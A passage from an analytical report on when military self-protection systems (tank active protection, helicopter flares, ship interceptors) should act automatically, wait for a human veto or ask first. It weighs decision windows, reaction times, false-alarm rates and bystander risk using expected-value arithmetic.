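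| Supersonic sea-skimmer on a ship | 28 km | 850 m/s† | 33 s | 10 s† + 13 s† | 10 s |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer on a ship | 28 km | 300 m/s† | 93 s | 10 s† + 24 s† | 60 s |
| Long-range missile on an aircraft | 60 km† | 1,000 m/s† | 60 s | 5 s† + 10 s† | 45 s |

The delays are less certain than the flight times. For the grenade, the only guide is Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army relies on radar, counter-fire, and signal processing for active protection*, which says such systems must detect and react "in milliseconds". For the shoulder-fired missile, Asian Military Review's *Turning Down The Heat* reports that a directed infrared countermeasure typically takes two to five seconds from detecting the missile to neutralising it. The ship's *t*₂ is based on the assumption that an interceptor flies at 700 metres per second and meets the missile 5 kilometres out. The interceptor takes about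 7 seconds to reach that point, and the missile would have taken another 6 or 17 seconds to reach the ship.

### How quickly people respond

Research in civil aviation shows how long trained people take to act on an alarm about something approaching fast. In NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023), six pilots in a motion simulator responded to a collision-avoidance system designed for helicopters. When the system gave an order such as "Climb, climb", they generally responded in under 5 seconds. In one set of hover trials they took 6 seconds because they first had to press a button to leave hover mode. When the system gave a warning and displayed which headings and climb rates were safe, they took about 3 to 10 seconds. During a landing approach, when it only warned of traffic, they took 20 to 30 seconds.

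NASA says some of the responses were fast because the pilots had their hands on the controls and no air traffic controller to consult. The simulated sensors also made no errors. A pilot under fire who has learned to distrust the alarm would probably be slower. The 20 to 30 seconds may overstate the time a pilot needs, because a traffic warning alone doesn't require immediate action and the pilots had time to look for the other aircraft.

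*Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, breaks the response to an aircraft on a collision course into steps, using figures from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. The pilot takes 0.1 seconds to see the object, 1 second to recognise an aircraft, 5 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4 to decide which way to turn and 0.4 to move the controls. The aircraft takes another 2 seconds to respond. Moving the controls takes only 0.4 of the pilot's 10.5 seconds, so a better-placed button would save little time.

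A pilot who has drilled the response "missile tone, press the button" can skip most of these steps. The pilot only has to recognise the tone, and NASA's results for direct orders suggest that this takes a few seconds at most. Identifying the source of a flash takes longer because the pilot needs more information. A pilot who suspects that it came from a friendly unit's rocket has to look outside or ask someone. According to the FAA, refocusing the eyes from the instrument panel to something a mile away alone takes one or two seconds.

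A pilot who approves flares by reflex at every missile warning will release them at every false alarm, just as the automatic mode would, but later. If the pilot has time to react but not to judge whether the warning is real, "prepare and ask" has almost no advantage over letting the system respond by itself.

However, people can refuse quickly when they already know the reason to refuse. In NASA's hover trials with full guidance, pilots departed from 15 of 35 orders. In 13 of those cases, they were ordered to descend but levelled off or climbed instead, mostly because they felt too close to the ground. They already knew about the ground before the alarm. Similarly, a tank commander who knows that infantry are standing beside the vehicle could refuse an interception in less time than it would take to identify an unknown aircraft.

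A pilot can refuse an order quickly and still be wrong. One of NASA's pilots began to descend when the system ordered a climb. But in two approach encounters, the aircraft nearly collided after the pilots obeyed an order to level off.

### What each window permits

The 0.1-second window for the grenade is shorter than the time it takes to move a hand, so an active protection system has to act on its own, as Trophy does.

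For the shoulder-fired missile, a drilled pilot might press the button in time if the launch is distant and the countermeasure is quick. At 1 kilometre, the pilot has no time to respond. Flares for this threat condition therefore have to be automatic if the crew is to rely on them, though whether they are worth their false alarms is a separate question. Automatic flares can also free the crew to decide whether to shoot back. In the U.S. Army's *Aircraft survivability equipment saving lives in war*, an Army aviator says that a missile warner that releases flares by itself reduces the crew's immediate workload and lets them act faster against whoever fired. He gives no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. The crew have more time to decide whether to shoot back than to decide on flares, and identity matters more in that decision.

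The supersonic sea-skimmer leaves the operator about 10 seconds, slightly less than the FAA's total for human time. An operator already watching the track might decide in time, but one who has to work out what the alarm refers to probably would not. "Prepare and ask" is risky here because the ship is undefended if the operator hesitates. "Act unless stopped" gives an alert operator some chance to prevent a mistake.

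The subsonic missile and the long-range missile leave time to ask for approval, and even to consult someone. If the pilot sees the long-range launch at once, 45 seconds may be enough for the system to only notify the pilot, who then chooses between jamming, chaff and a turn. If the warning comes when the missile is 20 kilometres away, the same delays leave 5 seconds, and the case for automatic release is much stronger.

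One vehicle can need several levels for the same reason. *Collaborative Point Paper on Active Protection Systems* (2006), from the US-Canadian defence-industry body NATIBO, describes systems in which the commander selects the countermeasure against anti-tank missiles and other threats at medium or long range. The system activates the countermeasure automatically against very fast missiles, tank rounds and grenades at short range. The paper compiles public information about systems and concepts and reports no test of this division, but one would expect it from the formula. An anti-tank missile flying at 250 metres per second would take 12 seconds to arrive from 3 kilometres away.

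### Why a veto needs time too

Vetoing a response takes a person about as long as approving one, because in both cases they have to notice the alarm, understand it and decide. Letting the system act unless stopped therefore doesn't solve the problem of short windows, even though the system never has to wait for an answer.

A veto can prevent a response only if the system announces the response and then waits. Against the shoulder-fired missile, a three-second wait would use up the whole window in the best case, and the flares would come too late in every other case. If the system doesn't wait, the crew can stop only the later flares, as in the earlier helicopter example.

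A system could also hold its response until the last useful moment, to give the person as long as possible to veto it. Even when the window is long, waiting can remove the chance of a second attempt. In the subsonic case, if a ship fires as soon as it has classified the missile, 10 seconds after detection, its interceptor meets the missile about 17 kilometres out. If the interceptor misses, the ship has roughly half a minute left to start a second attempt. If the ship waits the full 60 seconds for a veto, it gets only one attempt. In the supersonic case, it gets only one attempt to intercept the missile at the assumed distance of 5 kilometres or more, whether or not it waits.

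Ousborne points out that intercepts very close to the ship risk damage from debris, which is another reason not to wait. The useful window is therefore shorter than the calculated one, though a crew might reasonably give up a second shot by waiting if it seriously doubted what the radar was tracking.

### Several attacks at once

All of these windows assume a single threat. Ousborne describes anti-ship missiles that can control their thrust or fly through set waypoints so that several arrive almost together. He gives no measurements of how operators cope with this, but the effect on their time can be calculated. If one operator has to judge each missile separately, a decision on the *k*-th missile comes in time only if

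*k* × *J* ≤ *W* + (*k* − 1) × *s*

where *J* is the time for one judgement, *W* is the window for a single missile, and *s* is the interval between their appearances. With the FAA's 10.5 seconds for *J* and 60 seconds for *W*, the operator can deal with five subsonic missiles that appear together. If they appear 5 seconds apart, the operator can deal with ten. For supersonic missiles, with a window of 10 seconds, even the first decision is slightly late.

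Real operators may be faster when several tracks look alike, or slower because they keep switching between them. Still, the number of attackers can change how much control a person has, even if nobody changes the mode. If six subsonic missiles appear together in "prepare and ask" mode, the ship does not respond to the sixth. In "act unless stopped" mode, the ship fires at the sixth without a human judgement, so the system in effect acts unattended against that missile.

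An operator can save time by approving one response to the whole group. This may be sensible when the missiles come from the same direction at the same speed, but the operator is judging the group as a whole and may not notice that one of the tracks is something else. Adding operators also helps if they can divide the tracks quickly, but the pilot of a single-seat aircraft has nobody to share them with.

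Threats can also queue for equipment. Ousborne notes that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships have few fire-control channels, the radar links that guide interceptors to their targets. If a ship has two channels and four missiles arrive together, the third has to wait until a channel is free. Ten seconds of hesitation over the first missile can delay the response to the third, even if the operator approves the third instantly. Ousborne proposes that operators manage the defence through doctrine set beforehand instead of reacting to each threat in real time.

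### Buying time with earlier detection

Earlier detection leaves more time for a decision. Each extra kilometre of warning adds about 3.3 seconds against the subsonic missile and 1.2 against the supersonic one. Raising the ship's radar from 20 to 30 metres above the water adds about 4 kilometres, or 14 and 5 seconds respectively. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile, or more than four minutes of flight even at supersonic speed. That horizon accounts only for the Earth's curve, so the radar may not detect a small missile that far away. The ship also needs a working data link to receive the warning.

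Receivers that detect the missile's own radar can help too. Naval Forces' *Sharing is Caring* explains that they can often detect sea-skimmers at longer range than a radar can, because a signal that has travelled one way is stronger than an echo. But a receiver on the same mast as the radar has nearly the same horizon, and it detects nothing while the missile's radar is off or if the missile homes on heat.

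Extra time is useful only if people are allowed to act on it. In NASA's cruise trials, pilots in both groups of encounters received an early warning. When they could manoeuvre on that warning, with guidance, they came closer than the safe distance in 1 of 60 encounters, compared with 15 of 60 when they had to wait for a direct order. Early action also reduced the number of orders from 60 to 19, so the pilots resolved most encounters before the system issued an order. A ship's crew could benefit in the same way if it were free to query or turn away from a contact early.

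Designers can also try to shorten the time a person takes to decide. *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018) describes logic that takes sensor data on a drone, assesses the threat and recommends a response. The team designed it because defence organisations told them that existing equipment could detect and attack drones but gave operators little help between those two steps. They ran the logic in computer simulations with assumed sensor capabilities, which cannot show how many seconds it would save a real operator. NASA's results suggest that guidance can save ten seconds or more, but the slowest responses came during landing approaches and the faster ones during cruise and hover, so the phase of flight may explain some of the difference.

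Sometimes no sensor can give an operator enough time to decide. Even a sensor that instantly detected the grenade fired from 100 metres would leave less than 0.3 seconds. Detecting an aircraft that might be friendly at twice the distance gives the operator more time, but not necessarily better evidence. An attacker can also cancel the gain from earlier detection by using faster missiles. If the missile's speed rises from 300 to 850 metres per second, the ship has to detect it almost three times as far away to have the same time before impact.

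For weapons fired from close by, the only way to gain more time is to respond before the launch. Jackman tested this by simulating flare releases by a jet flying at 1 kilometre, with attacks from 240 positions. Without flares, the jet escaped about 19% of the older type of missile. When it released them while the attacker was still aiming, it escaped 83%. When it released them a second later, after the missile's seeker had locked on but before launch, it escaped all but two. In a real attack, the crew could not time the release like this, because a heat-seeking missile gives off nothing for their sensors to detect while the attacker is aiming. They would have to release flares on suspicion and accept that most would burn out with no missile in the air.

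## When is an automatic response worth its mistakes?

A system that releases flares at every alarm will waste most of them if most of its alarms are false. This can still be worthwhile, because a few wasted flares are a small loss compared with losing a helicopter and its crew. It is less clear whether an automatic response is worthwhile for an interceptor that might injure a soldier standing beside the vehicle. Decision theory offers a way to compare the two cases, but it requires numbers that armies rarely publish.

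### Choosing between a human and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion based on expected value for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The user must supply the probability that a failure occurs, the miss and false-alarm probabilities for both the person and the machine, and the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

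In the simplest form of such a comparison, right decisions cost nothing, and each candidate has

expected cost = *q* × *m* × *C*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *a* × *C*₂

where *q* is the chance that a failure is present, *m* is the share of failures the candidate misses, and *a* is the share of normal cases it mistakes for failures. *C*₁ is the cost of a miss and *C*₂ the cost of a false alarm. The job goes to the candidate with the lower total. A machine that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms does well when misses are very costly. A slower, more sceptical person does well when failures are rare and false alarms are expensive.

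In a self-protection system, a machine usually raises the alarm before a person gets involved, so the useful comparison is between responding at once and asking the person first.

### A version for alarms

The rule below adapts the expected-value approach to that choice, and is not Sheridan and Parasuraman's own formula. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that an alarm is real
- *e*, the share of real attacks that the response defeats
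- *L*, the loss from an attack that nobody answers
- *F*, the cost of a needless response
- *t*, the share of real alarms that the operator approves in time
- *f*, the share of false alarms that the operator wrongly approves

A system that responds to every alarm suffers the loss *L* only when the attack is real and the response fails, but it pays *F* at every false alarm. Its average loss per alarm is

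*p* (1 − *e*) *L* + (1 − *p*) *F*

A system that asks first responds to a share *t* of the real alarms and a share *f* of the false ones. Its average loss per alarm is

*p* (1 − *t* *e*) *L* + (1 − *p*) *f* *F*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that automatic action is better when

*p* · *e* · *L* · (1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*) · *F* · (1 − *f*)

The left side is the loss that automatic action prevents because approval would have come too late or not at all. The right side is the loss caused by needless responses that an operator would have refused. Neither side includes attacks that the sensors miss, because the system does not respond to them in either mode.

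If the operator approves every real alarm in time, *t* is 1 and automatic action has no advantage. If the operator approves every false alarm by reflex, *f* is 1 and asking for approval prevents no mistakes.

Asking an operator is better than not responding at all only if *p* · *t* · *e* · *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*. An operator who is often late and easily fooled can do more harm than good. An active protection system leaves no time to ask, so its crew can only set it to respond automatically or turn it off. The automatic setting is better when *p* · *e* · *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *F*.

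The same arithmetic applies to "act unless stopped", if the system can wait long enough for a veto. Suppose an operator answers 40% of alarms in time and, of those, approves a response to three-quarters of the real ones and half of the false ones. If the system needs approval to act, it responds to 30% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. If it acts unless stopped, it responds to 90% and 80%. The operator's judgement is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the 60% of alarms that get no answer in time.

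### How rare threats change the meaning of an alarm

The chance that an alarm is real depends on both the sensor and how common attacks are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sensor events is a real launch, where an event is anything the processor has to classify, such as a bright point. The sensor detects 99% of launches and gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless events. Of 100,000 events, 100 are launches, which produce 99 alarms. The other 99,900 are harmless and produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so *p* is about 9%.

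In general, with *D* for the detection rate and *A* for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that cause an alarm),

*p* = *q* *D* / (*q* *D* + (1 − *q*) *A*)

The same sensor gives very different values of *p* in different places.

| Share of sensor events that are launches | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% |

A buyer cannot tell from the sensor's accuracy alone how a crew should treat its alarms. Leonardo DRS (2023), which markets Trophy in the United States, claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" for it in a data sheet that gives no number. Even with a number, the buyer would need to know how often the vehicle comes under fire. If the sensor gives one false alarm per 100 operating hours and the vehicle comes under fire once per 1,000 hours, about 9% of the alarms are real.

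A real rocket that is going to miss also counts as a false alarm in this calculation, because responding to it is needless. Leonardo DRS says that Trophy engages only threats that endanger the vehicle, which should raise *p* if the system predicts their paths well.

### A worked example

Let *L* be 1,000, which sets the scale for everything else, and let *e* be 0.8, *t* 0.3 and *f* 0.2. These values are invented, though the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) says that Drozd, a Soviet active protection system used in Afghanistan, reportedly had a success rate of 0.8 against rocket-propelled grenades.

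With *p* at 9%, the left side of the rule is about 50. If the response is a few flares and *F* is 1, the right side is about 0.7, so the system should release them automatically. If the response is much more harmful and *F* is 100, the right side is about 73, so the system should ask. The two sides are equal when *F* is about 69.

The table gives the total losses over 100,000 sensor events, leaving out the one launch that the sensor misses.

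| Case | Automatic | Ask first | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 1 | 20,800 | 75,400 | 99,000 |
| *F* = 100 | 119,700 | 95,200 | 99,000 |
| *F* = 100, false-positive rate 0.4% | 59,800 | 83,200 | 99,000 |
| *F* = 1,000, *t* = 0.9 | 1,018,800 | 227,500 | 99,000 |

In the third case, a better sensor cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.4% and still detects 99% of launches. About 20% of its alarms are real, so automatic action becomes the better choice even when *F* is 100. An army that wants to automate a risky response may therefore gain more from improving the sensor than from debating the level of automation.

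A designer could also reach a 0.4% false-alarm rate by raising the alarm threshold on the old sensor. Under the bell-curve model of sensor scores, this would lower its detection rate to about 97.7%. In automatic mode, the extra missed launches would add about 1,000 to the total loss over the 100,000 events. Avoiding about 600 false alarms would reduce the loss by about 60,000 if *F* is 100, but by only 600 if *F* is 1. The higher threshold is therefore clearly better for the harmful response and slightly worse for flares, which is a good reason to give the two responses different thresholds.

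The best threshold also depends on whether a person checks the alarm. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled a machine and a human who watch partly overlapping, noisy information. They found that designers usually set the threshold to optimise the machine's own detection and false-alarm rates, which does not give the best results for the machine and human together. A designer who changes a response from automatic to "prepare and ask" should therefore reconsider the threshold.

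In the last case, the operator has much more time and approves 90% of real alarms. Asking the operator is far better than automatic action, but never responding is better than both, because the operator still approves a fifth of false alarms. That leads to about 200 needless responses at a cost of 1,000 each. Asking becomes the best option only if the operator approves fewer than about 7% of false alarms. This may be realistic, since more time allows more careful checks, but extra time is not enough without better evidence to examine.

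### False alarms in service

False alarms can matter even when the automatic response is only to release flares. The US Army's Common Missile Warning System (CMWS) detects missiles and triggers flares automatically. *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, a 2005 assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports that the Army sent about 68 aircraft with CMWS to the Middle East and Central Asia that year, most of them Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The Army then stopped using the system there because it observed a high false-alarm rate. It resumed using CMWS after giving crews more training, and monitored it closely while working with the contractor on new software.

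DOT&E gives no false-alarm rate. With the values in the worked example, switching off automatic flares would make sense only if fewer than about 1 alarm in 800 were real. Either CMWS had a very large number of false alarms, or a needless release did the Army much more harm than the example's value of 1. A helicopter that wastes flares early in a flight may have none left when it needs them.

Part of the remedy was a version of the software tailored to current operations. According to DOT&E, the latest changes aimed at good performance against a reduced list of threats, with priority for those relevant to these operations. A shorter list can lower the false-alarm rate because the software classifies fewer patterns as missiles. But aircraft moved to another war could be exposed to missiles that aren't on the list, so someone has to keep track of why it was shortened.

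The Army authorised full production of CMWS in May 2006. In a later report, DOT&E judged it effective and suitable for operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, but its detailed report to Congress was classified. According to DOT&E, testing of a newer Army missile-warning system, which ended in 2022, also produced data on false alarms, although the Army had cut the number of test conditions to save time. False alarms often come from unusual sources, which a shorter test may not include.

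### What a needless response costs

Wasting a decoy matters more when fewer are left. In the simulated VIDS tank, the default response uses four of 64 smoke grenades. The first false alarm does little harm beyond the lost grenades, but 16 would empty the launchers and leave the tank without smoke until someone reloads it. A crew might reasonably start a mission with smoke on automatic and switch to requiring their approval when few grenades remain.

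Smoke or flares can also reveal the platform's position. This does harm mostly in false alarms, because an enemy who has just fired usually knows where the target is. The radars of an active protection system may also give a vehicle away. The Congressional Research Service notes that they can affect the vehicle's electromagnetic signature. But the radars transmit whether or not there is an alarm, so this risk comes from switching the system on and does not belong in *F*.

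A response can interrupt what the crew is doing. The VIDS software turns the turret away from the gunner's target, and a helicopter pilot who reacts to a false missile warning may abandon a landing with troops on board. On a quiet road, the same interruption might do almost no harm. *F* therefore varies from minute to minute, but the crew may leave a mode switch in the same position for a whole mission.

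### Injuries near hard-kill systems

The most serious harm from a needless interception is an injury to someone nearby. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2012 Congressional Budget Office analysis, which found that most active protection systems then in development used explosive interceptors. The budget office called the risk to nearby soldiers and civilians "a great concern", made greater by automatic launch. The United States and Israel had tended to choose interceptors that reduced the danger but did not remove it. The Research Service adds that such systems would be less useful if they had to be switched off near infantry or in towns.

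In Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS* (2018), an official at Rafael, Trophy's maker, puts the chance of harm to nearby troops or civilians at less than 1%, even if the incoming warhead explodes. He says that Trophy fires a small number of projectiles at a specific point on the warhead rather than spraying a wide area. He also says that a tank commander had his head out of the hatch during some interceptions and was not hurt, and that Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks that carry Trophy. Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018) reports that Israeli forces did not have to change their tactics, but warns that US marines might need to change theirs to protect infantry near the tanks.

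The claim would matter a lot if it were right. Suppose, for illustration, that an injured soldier counts as 250 on the scale where *L* is 1,000. A 1% risk of one injury then adds only 2.5 to *F*. With the other values in the worked example unchanged, switching Trophy off would become the better choice only if the risk reached about 32%.

But the public evidence cannot confirm the 1% figure. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 interceptions with people nearby and no injuries. Rafael's official mentions a few cases but gives no total. The figure also concerns interceptions of real warheads. In a needless launch, no warhead can explode, but nothing stops Trophy's projectiles either. Rafael has an interest in a low figure, and the Research Service reports that the Army tested several makers' systems at Congress's request and found that they did not successfully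 demonstrate industry's claims.

Independent tests have collected better data, but the results are not public. In 2017, the US Army used seven Trophy live-fire tests to assess how fragments might injure soldiers on foot. DOT&E does not report the findings, and it warns that performance results from that phase are probably optimistic because the contractors had too much influence over the tests. Another 62 live-fire tests had been completed by September 2019. DOT&E criticised the lack of real-time casualty assessment in the accompanying field exercises, which made it harder for the unit to develop tactics for using Trophy. Later tests included clutter, gunfire and nearby vehicles, but DOT&E says the results will go into a classified report.

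An interception can also harm bystanders when the attack is real. Replacing *e* · *L* in the rule with *e* · *L* − *H* accounts for this, where *H* is the harm that a justified interception does to people nearby, minus the harm the weapon would have done to them. Army officials told the Research Service that interceptors are fairly small and that the incoming projectile might be much more dangerous to the surroundings. If so, *H* could be negative, and soldiers beside the tank could be safer with the system on, although they gain nothing from an interception at a false alarm.

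Some designs reduce the danger by intercepting the weapon very close to the vehicle. Breaking Defense (2018) also reported the German company Rheinmetall's argument that systems like Trophy cause an explosion 30 to 40 feet from the vehicle, where friendly infantry are likely to be. Rheinmetall sells a close-range rival, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, just as Rafael does in its figure. European Security & Defence's *Active protection systems* (2024) describes another close-range design, I2C, which intercepts the threat when it is centimetres away and is meant to burn the warhead's explosive without detonating it.

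Intercepting so late may have a drawback. DOT&E points out that even a successful interception can leave damage, and that the Army relied on the Abrams tank's thick armour to absorb what remained of the weapon. A lighter vehicle has less armour to do this. Intercepting closer to the vehicle could therefore lower both *F* and *e*, and a buyer would need test results for the particular vehicle to know which effect was larger.

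An automatic response endangers infantry most when they are getting in or out of their vehicle. Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023) reports that senior non-commissioned officers asked for a way to put selected protection zones on standby while soldiers board or leave a Bradley troop carrier. Like a VIDS safety sector, this would leave the automatic response on in the other zones. The War Zone's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems* reports that the US Marine Corps also plans to fit active protection to its amphibious troop carriers, so more vehicles will probably need this option.

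### When the probabilities are unknown

Launches are too rare for crews to estimate *p* from their own experience, even when they find out which alarms were real. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. For flares with *F* at 1, automatic release is better than asking if more than about 1 alarm in 700 is real. An air force can be very uncertain about *p* and still be confident that it is above that threshold. With *F* at 100, the threshold is 1 in 8. Two analysts who estimated *p* at 5% and 20% from the same records would recommend opposite settings, and the records wouldn't settle which was right.

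Estimates made in one place can also be wrong in another. The Research Service notes that clutter (objects and terrain that return misleading echoes) can create false targets for an active protection system. A false-alarm rate measured on an open test range may be much lower than the rate on a city street.

The operator's performance also depends on the alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have had many false alarms start to ignore the system. This lowers *t*, which makes automatic action look better even though the alarms have not improved. In the worked example with *F* at 100, suppose that distrust reduces *t* from 0.3 to zero while *f* stays at 0.2. The loss from asking is then about 119,000, almost as much as the 119,700 from automatic action. Someone who compared only these two might automate, but the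 false alarms that caused the distrust would remain, and leaving the system off would give a smaller loss of 99,000.

### An enemy who provokes alarms

The rule treats *p* as a fact about the surroundings, like the chance of rain, but an enemy can change it. If a tank fires smoke automatically whenever a laser touches it, an enemy can flash a cheap laser at it until its smoke grenades run out, then attack. The better the enemy knows the rule set, the less reliably the crew can use past alarms to predict future ones.

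The Russian RPG-30 grenade launcher applies the same idea within a single attack. A second tube fires a small decoy rocket a fraction of a second before the main one. According to the Research Service, the decoy is intended to draw the active protection system's fire so that the system misses the main rocket. The sensor correctly detects an approaching rocket, so this is not a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Asking a person would not help, because nobody could tell the two rockets apart in the time available. A defender can raise *e* by carrying more interceptors or improving the sensors, but changing the level of automation does little.

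The Research Service warns that opponents could also exploit the restrictions an army places on its own systems. If crews always switch off active protection when infantry get out, an enemy who has noticed this will wait for that moment to fire. The share of real attacks would then be highest when the system is off. A commander can make this harder by varying the routine or by switching off protection only on the side where the soldiers are.

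### Losses that do not fit on one scale

The calculation needs *L* and *F* in the same units, which is easy for flares and difficult for people. Counting an injured soldier as 250 when a vehicle and its crew count as 1,000 is a moral judgement, though it may look like a technical assumption. Adding up the losses also hides who suffers them. The crew gets the benefit of an automatic interceptor, while much of the risk falls on infantry outside or on civilians who had no part in the decision.

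Alternatively, a commander might first forbid any automatic response with more than a 1% chance of injuring a bystander, then use expected value only to choose among the rest. This avoids assigning a value to an injury in every case, though choosing 1% over 5% is still a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. It also makes Rafael's unverified figure much more important, because a risk just above the limit would rule the system out.

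Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. A common one is minimax, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In the worked example with *F* at 100, if the alarm is real, the average loss is 200 with automatic action and 760 with asking. If the alarm is false, the loss is 100 with automatic action and 20 with asking. Automatic action has the smaller worst-case loss, so minimax favours it, whereas expected value favoured asking.

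Minimax needs no estimate of *p*, which is useful when *p* is unknown or the enemy controls it. But it leads to the same choice whether one alarm in two is real or one in a million, so it is a poor guide for a helicopter on a routine flight far from fighting.

Another weakness of expected value is that it describes an average over many alarms. An army with hundreds of helicopters will come close to that average, and can accept an occasional loss in return for fewer needless responses. A crew may face only one real missile, and will probably care much more about surviving it than about wasting flares or being embarrassed by a false alarm. The people who write the rule set and the people who fly with it can therefore prefer different settings even when they agree on every number.

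## Which level suits which tactical situation?

The best level of automation can change during a single flight. A helicopter that descends from 3,000 metres to 50 has less time to respond to a missile, probably gets more false alarms from fires and vehicles, and has less room to recover from a mistaken turn. A commander can decide beforehand which level to use in each kind of situation, since nobody can recalculate expected losses at every change. At a NATO symposium in 2002, Cook, Cranmer, Adams and Angus proposed such a scheme for aircraft.

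The levels in the scheme differ in whether the system identifies some or all of the required conditions and in what it does next. It may respond, prepare a response and notify the crew, or only notify the crew.

| Conditions the system identifies | What it does next | Situation | Nearest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Responds | Low flight among shoulder-fired missiles | Act unless stopped, or act unattended |
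| Some | Notifies the crew | High altitude, where missiles take time to arrive | Notify only |
| Some | Notifies the crew | Neutral or allied forces present | Notify only |
| All | Responds | Stealthy approach that shortens the warning | Act unless stopped, or act unattended |
| All | Prepares a response and notifies the crew | Neutral or allied forces present | Prepare and ask, if the system then waits |
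| All | Notifies the crew | Neutral or allied forces present | Notify only |

One of these rows concerns neutral emitters and two concern coalition operations, where the main difficulty is whose signal the sensors have picked up.

Two amounts of identification and three actions make six combinations. The scheme also has six rows, but "some, notify" appears twice and "some, prepare and notify" is missing. This may be a mistake, or the authors may have thought that a system with an incomplete identification should not choose a response. Either way, the scheme leaves out systems that are unsure of the threat but have a response ready in case the crew wants it.

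The scheme also does not distinguish supervised from unattended action. "Responds" covers both a jammer that the pilot can switch off after two seconds and flares that leave the aircraft before anyone hears the alarm.

The phrase "some of the required conditions" can mean two things, and a designer would build very different equipment for each. The system may check only part of what a person would want to know about a threat, for example that an object is approaching on a constant bearing but not which missile it is. Or it may cover only some threats, such as missile launches but not radar locks.

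### Low flight

Flying low hides a helicopter from distant radars but brings it within reach of anyone on the ground with a shoulder-fired missile. Hills and trees block many long shots, so launches tend to come from close range. From 1.5 kilometres, a missile at 600 metres per second arrives in 2.5 seconds. A countermeasure that needs 2 seconds leaves the pilot half a second to respond, so on time alone the recommendation to automate the response is right.

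Both meanings of "some" make sense here. Waiting to identify the exact missile would leave too little time for the flares to work. Automating only the responses to missile launches would leave radar locks to the pilot, who at low level often has time to drop behind a hill.

The harm done by an error depends on what the automatic response is, which the scheme does not specify. With the invented values used earlier for a hurried operator, releasing flares automatically is better than asking first if more than about 1 alarm in 700 is real. Suppose instead that the response is an automatic hard turn at a height of 50 metres, with a 1 in 50 chance of hitting the ground. If losing the helicopter counts as 1,000 units of harm, each needless turn does 20 units on average. Even if the turn is as effective against missiles as the flares are, automating it is worthwhile only if more than about 1 alarm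 in 36 is real. A crew could therefore sensibly leave flares on automatic but decide for itself whether to turn.

### High altitude

The case for notification is that a missile needs time to climb. Most shoulder-fired missiles cannot reach an aircraft at 10 kilometres at all, which removes the attacks with the shortest windows. For larger missiles, the time depends on the straight-line distance from the launcher:

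distance to fly = √(height² + ground distance²)

The table uses a height of 10 kilometres, an average missile speed of 1,000 metres per second and 15 seconds of system delays. The assumed speed and delays are the same as in the earlier long-range example.

| Ground distance to launcher | Distance to fly | Flight time | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 10 km | 10 s | none |
| 20 km | 22 km | 22 s | 7 s |
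| 40 km | 41 km | 41 s | 26 s |
| 60 km | 61 km | 61 s | 46 s |

A pilot who needs the FAA's 10.5 seconds to see, judge and act has enough time only if the launcher is at least 23 kilometres away. A pilot who flies directly over a hidden battery does not have that long at any altitude. Altitude can stand in for distance when the crew knows roughly where the launchers are.

That knowledge is getting harder to rely on. European Security & Defence's *Ripples in the air rupture in the ether* (2025) describes Russian air defences as "sprawling" and "multi-layered", with long-range weapons that reach well inside NATO territory. A high-flying aircraft may be within range of several kinds of missile at once, some launched from far enough away to leave time to think and others from much closer.

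Errors are also a reason to involve the pilot at this height. Suppose the pilot approves 95% of real alarms in time instead of 30%, while 9% of alarms are real and the other values stay the same. Asking the pilot is then better than acting automatically for any response whose needless use carries a penalty above about 5. A few flares would still fall below that, but jamming that reveals the aircraft, or a turn that takes it off its route, could easily exceed it.

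This supports asking the pilot, but the authors recommend only notifying. The difference matters because choosing takes time. Deciding which way to turn accounts for 4 of the FAA's 10.5 seconds. If the system had a suitable response ready and this saved all 4 seconds, the pilot could cope with launchers as close as 19 kilometres instead of 23. The missing combination, "some, prepare and notify", would therefore be useful here. However, a system that has only partly identified a missile may prepare the wrong response, and the pilot may accept it out of complacency, which JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* describes in people supervising automatic systems.

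A designer could add a fallback that notifies the pilot first and releases countermeasures automatically once the estimated time to impact drops below, say, 12 seconds. With the delays assumed here, this would help against launchers between about 11 and 23 kilometres away, where an automatic response is fast enough but a pilot's is not, and it would leave more distant launches to the pilot. Against a battery directly below, even an automatic response would come too late. The fallback needs a fairly good estimate of the missile's distance, but a sensor that only receives ultraviolet or infrared radiation does not measure distance directly.

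### A stealthy approach

A crew has less time to respond when an attacker gets close before the sensors detect it. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so an aircraft that returns one ten-thousandth of the usual echo can get to a tenth of the usual range before the radar detects it. If the radar detects an ordinary fighter at 100 kilometres, it would detect this stealthy one at 10 kilometres. A missile fired from that distance at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 10 seconds.

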